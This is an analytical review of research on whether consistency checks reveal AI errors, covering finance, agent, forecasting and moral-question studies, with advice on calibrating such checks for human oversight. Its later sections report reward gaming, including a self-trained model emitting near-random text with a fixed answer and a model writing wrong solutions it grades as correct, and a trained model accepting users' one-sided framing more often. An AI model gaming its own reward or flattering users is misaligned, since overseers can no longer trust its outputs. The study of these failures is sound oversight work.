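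Consistency checks find mistakes even in very strong systems. Fluri and his co-authors tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position in a way that makes no difference to the game changed its estimated chance of winning by as much as 69%. They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record, an inconsistency that a supervisor can recognize as a mistake without knowing who deserves bail.

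A contradiction between a model's verdicts proves that there is an error, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that denies bail to everyone never contradicts itself. Fluri and colleagues compare this to software testing, where finding no bugs doesn't mean that there are none. The number of contradictions found also depends on how the test cases are chosen. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions likely to cause failures instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many failures.

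### How many errors do the checks miss?

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* measured this on financial questions, which have clear answer keys. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of an exam for investment analysts, an exam for market technicians, and calculations from financial tables. Other models altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and wrote three variants of each kind. The answers to the original and its three variants counted as consistent if they scored at least 0.8 on an entropy-based scale from 0 to 1. The results, over 23,170 observations, were:

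| Answers | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. If a supervisor accepted only consistent answers, the error rate among them would be a third lower than among all answers. But the supervisor would still accept 60% of the errors, because about 90% of the answers were consistent.

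Raising the consistency cutoff from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. The paper argues from this that a stricter cutoff wouldn't help, but the drop is small mostly because the study used so few variants. Four multiple-choice answers can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.59 or 1, so any cutoff above 0.59 already requires all four to match. A stricter test would need more variants, and the study doesn't show how many errors that would catch.

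Testing more variants of each question probably wouldn't catch most of the consistent errors. By the paper's count, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant in 77.7% of them. That share should be close to 100% if the cutoff for consistency is unanimity. It was 100% for reordered options but 0% for added irrelevant text, so the overall figure probably depends partly on how the software compared answers. Either way, many of the errors are stable, and asking again will produce the same wrong answer.

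Asking a second model helps less than it would if the two models made mistakes independently. Of the 4,264 items the study used to compare them, both models made consistent errors on 159, which is 3.5 times the 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. The true ratio may be higher, because 45 is the number expected if each model is wrong about 10% of the time, and that rate fits all errors, not just consistent ones. Counting all errors, the models shared 282, or 6.3 times as many as expected.

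The paper's conclusion that comparing models doesn't detect these errors is too strong. If each model made consistent errors on 5% to 6% of the shared items, as the overall rates suggest, the second model repeated roughly 60% to 75% of the first model's errors. Its answers to the rest were different or unsteady, so comparing the models would have exposed those errors.

These numbers are less precise than the sample size suggests. All 23,170 observations come from 800 questions, so one question that a model always gets wrong can count many times. The numbers also vary with the type of question. Consistent errors made up 48% of all errors on the easier analyst exam and 83% on the calculations. Because the numbers vary this much within finance, the 60% can't be used as an estimate for moral questions.

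### Consistent answers to hard questions

An average error rate is also a poor guide to hard questions, where a supervisor most needs help. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models as agents, meaning that they worked in several steps, searching for documents and reading them. Each model attempted 200 factual questions ten times. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if it took at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on those questions and 41% to 65% on questions where the model took four or more sequences.

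On the 36 hardest questions, the models were consistent in 61 cases, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. This is weaker evidence against relying on consistency than it seems, because Mehta defined a question as hard if the same four models averaged below 40% on it. Most answers to these questions were therefore bound to be wrong, consistent or not. The scoring was also too strict, since about 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

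Removing those leaves about 36 wrong answers out of 61, or 60%. With more lenient scoring, every model was 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate on hard questions when it was consistent than when it was inconsistent, though each group contained only 9 to 24 questions. So consistency was still somewhat informative, but a supervisor who expected consistent answers to be right 85% of the time would have greatly overestimated their accuracy.

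Question difficulty explained much of the overall link between consistency and accuracy. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of different action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta attributes the Claude result to the model being consistent and correct on most questions, which left little variation to measure. Difficulty probably plays the same role in moral questions, where models tend to be more consistent and to match the label more often when humans agree with one another.

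Withholding unstable answers was still useful. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but 38% to 46% of questions went unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point. Taking a majority vote instead of withholding answers added at most two points for any model.

Consistency was also a better warning sign of wrong answers than the models' stated confidence. Mehta compared how often each measure ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where guessing gives 50%. Across the three models compared, the rate was 65% to 74% for consistency and 48% to 55% for stated confidence.

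However, checking for consistency misses a larger share of errors in more consistent models. Claude was the most consistent of the four models, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it behaved consistently. For Llama, the least consistent, the share was 25%. If future models are more consistent, their errors may be fewer but harder to find this way.

### Why forecasting is a better case

The best evidence in favour of consistency checks comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of events whose outcomes were decided after the models were trained but before the study, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).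 Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The paper measures inconsistency as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's contradictory probabilities. The table shows how this measure correlates with the Brier score for six of the paper's ten checks. A positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The last column is a new calculation.

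| Check | What must hold | Prediction-market questions | News questions | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Reworded questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| Negation | "A" and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Expected evidence | "A" equals its average over whether B happens | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| Conditional | "A" times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
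| Chained conditional | The same rule with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| But | "A or B" equals "A" plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |

For comparison, these forecasters' Brier scores correlated with their error rates on part of MMLU, a general exam, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The conditional check was therefore a better guide to forecasting accuracy than MMLU. The paraphrase check was about as good as MMLU on one question set and worse on the other.

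The last column suggests why. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including paraphrase, and fails only the three at the bottom of the table. On the news questions, those three had the highest correlations of the ten. A check that a useless forecaster passes can't do much to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where the correlation for the "but" check was only 0.20.

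Conditional checks also test more than repetition. A model passes a paraphrase check by giving the same number again, which it can do even if it has a fixed bias. A conditional check compares three different numbers, which are always consistent if they are the true probabilities but usually aren't if the model has a fixed bias. For example, a model that gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning the nomination and a 40% chance of winning the election if nominated must give a 20% chance of both. Suppose these are the true probabilities and another model halves all three, answering 25%, 20% and 10%. It can pass every paraphrase check, but it fails the conditional check because 25% times 20% is 5%, not 10%.

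These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, built from eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. With a dozen forecasters, a correlation of 0.57 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.86. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. They also acknowledge that the link exists partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

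### What carries over to moral questions

Contradictions still matter in ethics, because a model that calls the same act wrong in one wording and acceptable in another hasn't applied one standard to both, whatever the right standard is. But the proof that one answer must be wrong assumes a correct answer exists, as Fluri and colleagues state. It also assumes that the two answers exclude each other, which isn't always true of a forced choice. If two patients have equally good claims to a kidney, choosing one today and the other tomorrow may involve no mistake. Asking whether each option is permissible is therefore a better check than asking which to choose.

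The more informative logical checks are harder to build. Every forecaster has to accept the rules of probability, but few moral rules have that status. Nearly everyone would agree that an act can't become more acceptable only because it does more harm, and the bail test relies on a similar assumption. Other rules assume a particular moral theory. For example, a check might treat diverting a runaway trolley and pushing someone in front of it as equivalent because each kills one person to save five. That check would mark most people as inconsistent, and it would test whether a model is utilitarian rather than whether it is consistent. A model can also pass the weaker, widely accepted rules without any judgment, as with the flat curves in the study by Ajayi and colleagues.

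The biggest difference from the financial study is that moral questions have no neutral answer key. The financial study could count consistent errors because it had professionally validated answers. On moral questions, the key usually records what most people in some group think, so a model that consistently disagrees with it may be wrong, or may be right where the group is wrong. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a model that always condemned it would be scored as consistent but wrong. A supervisor could not tell from the model's consistency whether the model or the majority was mistaken.

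Some methods treat any large departure from the consensus as an error. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine the moral judgments of several models, giving more weight to the reliable ones, and then adjust the models that deviate most from the combined judgment. This makes the models agree more, but it would also move a model away from a correct judgment when the others were wrong.

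Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a verdict is correct, because models have similar moral leanings and may agree only because they share a bias. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) had GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models choose between options representing different moral values. All of them mostly chose care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity.

### Consistency as a training target

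*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent instead of only testing them for consistency. It suggests that models that behave consistently and describe their own behaviour reliably would be easier to oversee, because a supervisor could compare what they do with what they say. However, it concedes that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty".

One common method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With three samples, the wrong answer wins the vote with probability

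$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4\approx0.65.$$

Training therefore tends to make the wrong answer more likely, which makes it win more often in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model towards always giving the answer that was most likely at the start, whether right or wrong. On each training question, this has the same result as setting the original model's temperature to 0.

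Encouraging variety doesn't solve the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a method that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability. Such a method can stop the right answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer more likely than a wrong one held by the majority. In the paper's experiments, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but made single answers less accurate.

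Experiments in mathematics show that rewarding a model for consistency can improve its accuracy but can also ruin it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers. On problems it hadn't seen, the model's best score was about twice its score before training. On two of the three training sets, its best score matched the best achieved by training with real answer keys. On the largest set, accuracy started to fall after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, which made its answers extremely consistent but nearly useless.

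A few correct answers can prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model graded its own solutions and eventually learned to write wrong ones that it would grade as correct. Supplying true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes safeguards that work without labels but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. For moral questions, the few labels would have to come from people, who would then have a lot of influence over the result.

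No experiment of this kind seems to have used moral verdicts. The closest is the Gemma training in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which rewarded good arguments and made verdicts more consistent as a side effect. The model became less sensitive to the order of the options but accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of posts instead of 5.2%. Rescoring the same replies with a larger model also showed an increase. The paper warns that a consistency check would hide this problem, because a model can stick to a verdict that rests on a one-sided account.

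The gain in consistency didn't extend to other tasks either. When the trained model judged which of two arguments was better, reversing their order changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, so another run might give different figures.

Prompting for consistency has the same limitation. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between its forecasts for a question and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but those between its forecasts for paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks and found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy.

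Asking for consistent moral reasoning can also lower accuracy. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had six OpenAI models reason through moral questions in four steps. Accuracy was 60.8% when the models could draw on any ethical theory and 53.4% when they had to stick to one. The lower figure is an average over five assigned theories, so unsuitable theories may account for part of the drop. Without the four steps, the restriction made almost no difference (53.8% and 54.0%). When models could choose freely, reasoning that stayed with one theory was right only two percentage points more often than reasoning that switched at every step.

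Training a model to be consistent can also make its consistency useless for spotting errors. Suppose training made every answer in the financial study consistent without changing its accuracy. The error rate would still be 8.7%, but the 801 errors that had been inconsistent would no longer stand out. Novikova and colleagues point out that inconsistent answers can prompt users to check what a model tells them, so users would lose that warning too.

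### Flagging cases and calibrating first

Consistency is most useful for deciding what a person should review. In the financial study, a reviewer who checked only the inconsistent answers would have looked at about 10% of all answers and found 40% of the errors. Checking a random 10% of answers would have found about 10% of the errors. The reviewer should also check a random sample of consistent answers, because that is the only way to find errors the model makes consistently.

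When a model changes its verdict on a moral question, a person should review the case, but the change doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. It often means that the question is contested, in which case the most helpful response may be to explain the disagreement to the user. Picking the most frequent verdict would hide that disagreement.

Before relying on the flag, a supervisor should test it on labelled cases from the same kind of work, as *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* recommends. The paper suggests reporting the error rate among accepted answers, the share of errors that are consistent, and the share of those that are identical across variants. A few hundred cases can be enough to show whether consistent and inconsistent answers have different error rates. If the true rates were those of the financial study, 300 consistent answers would give an estimate of 5.8% plus or minus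 about 2.6 points, and 100 inconsistent ones would give 33.7% plus or minus about 9 points.

Disagreement among human labellers makes it harder to measure how often consistent moral verdicts are wrong. On the ETHICS items that Machidon and colleagues relabelled, a typical annotator disagreed with the majority about 6% of the time. If each case has only one label, an apparent error rate of 6% among consistent verdicts could come entirely from the labeller. Each case therefore needs several labels, and results should be reported separately for different levels of agreement among labellers.

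The supervisor also has to choose the standard for the labels. A hospital with a written policy on allocating organs, for example, can have trained staff label cases by that policy, so that a "wrong" verdict is one that breaks the hospital's rules. The calibration would then show how often consistent verdicts break the rules, but not whether the rules are good. The hospital would need to repeat the calibration whenever the model or the mix of cases changes, and should keep the test cases out of training so that the model can't learn to pass them.
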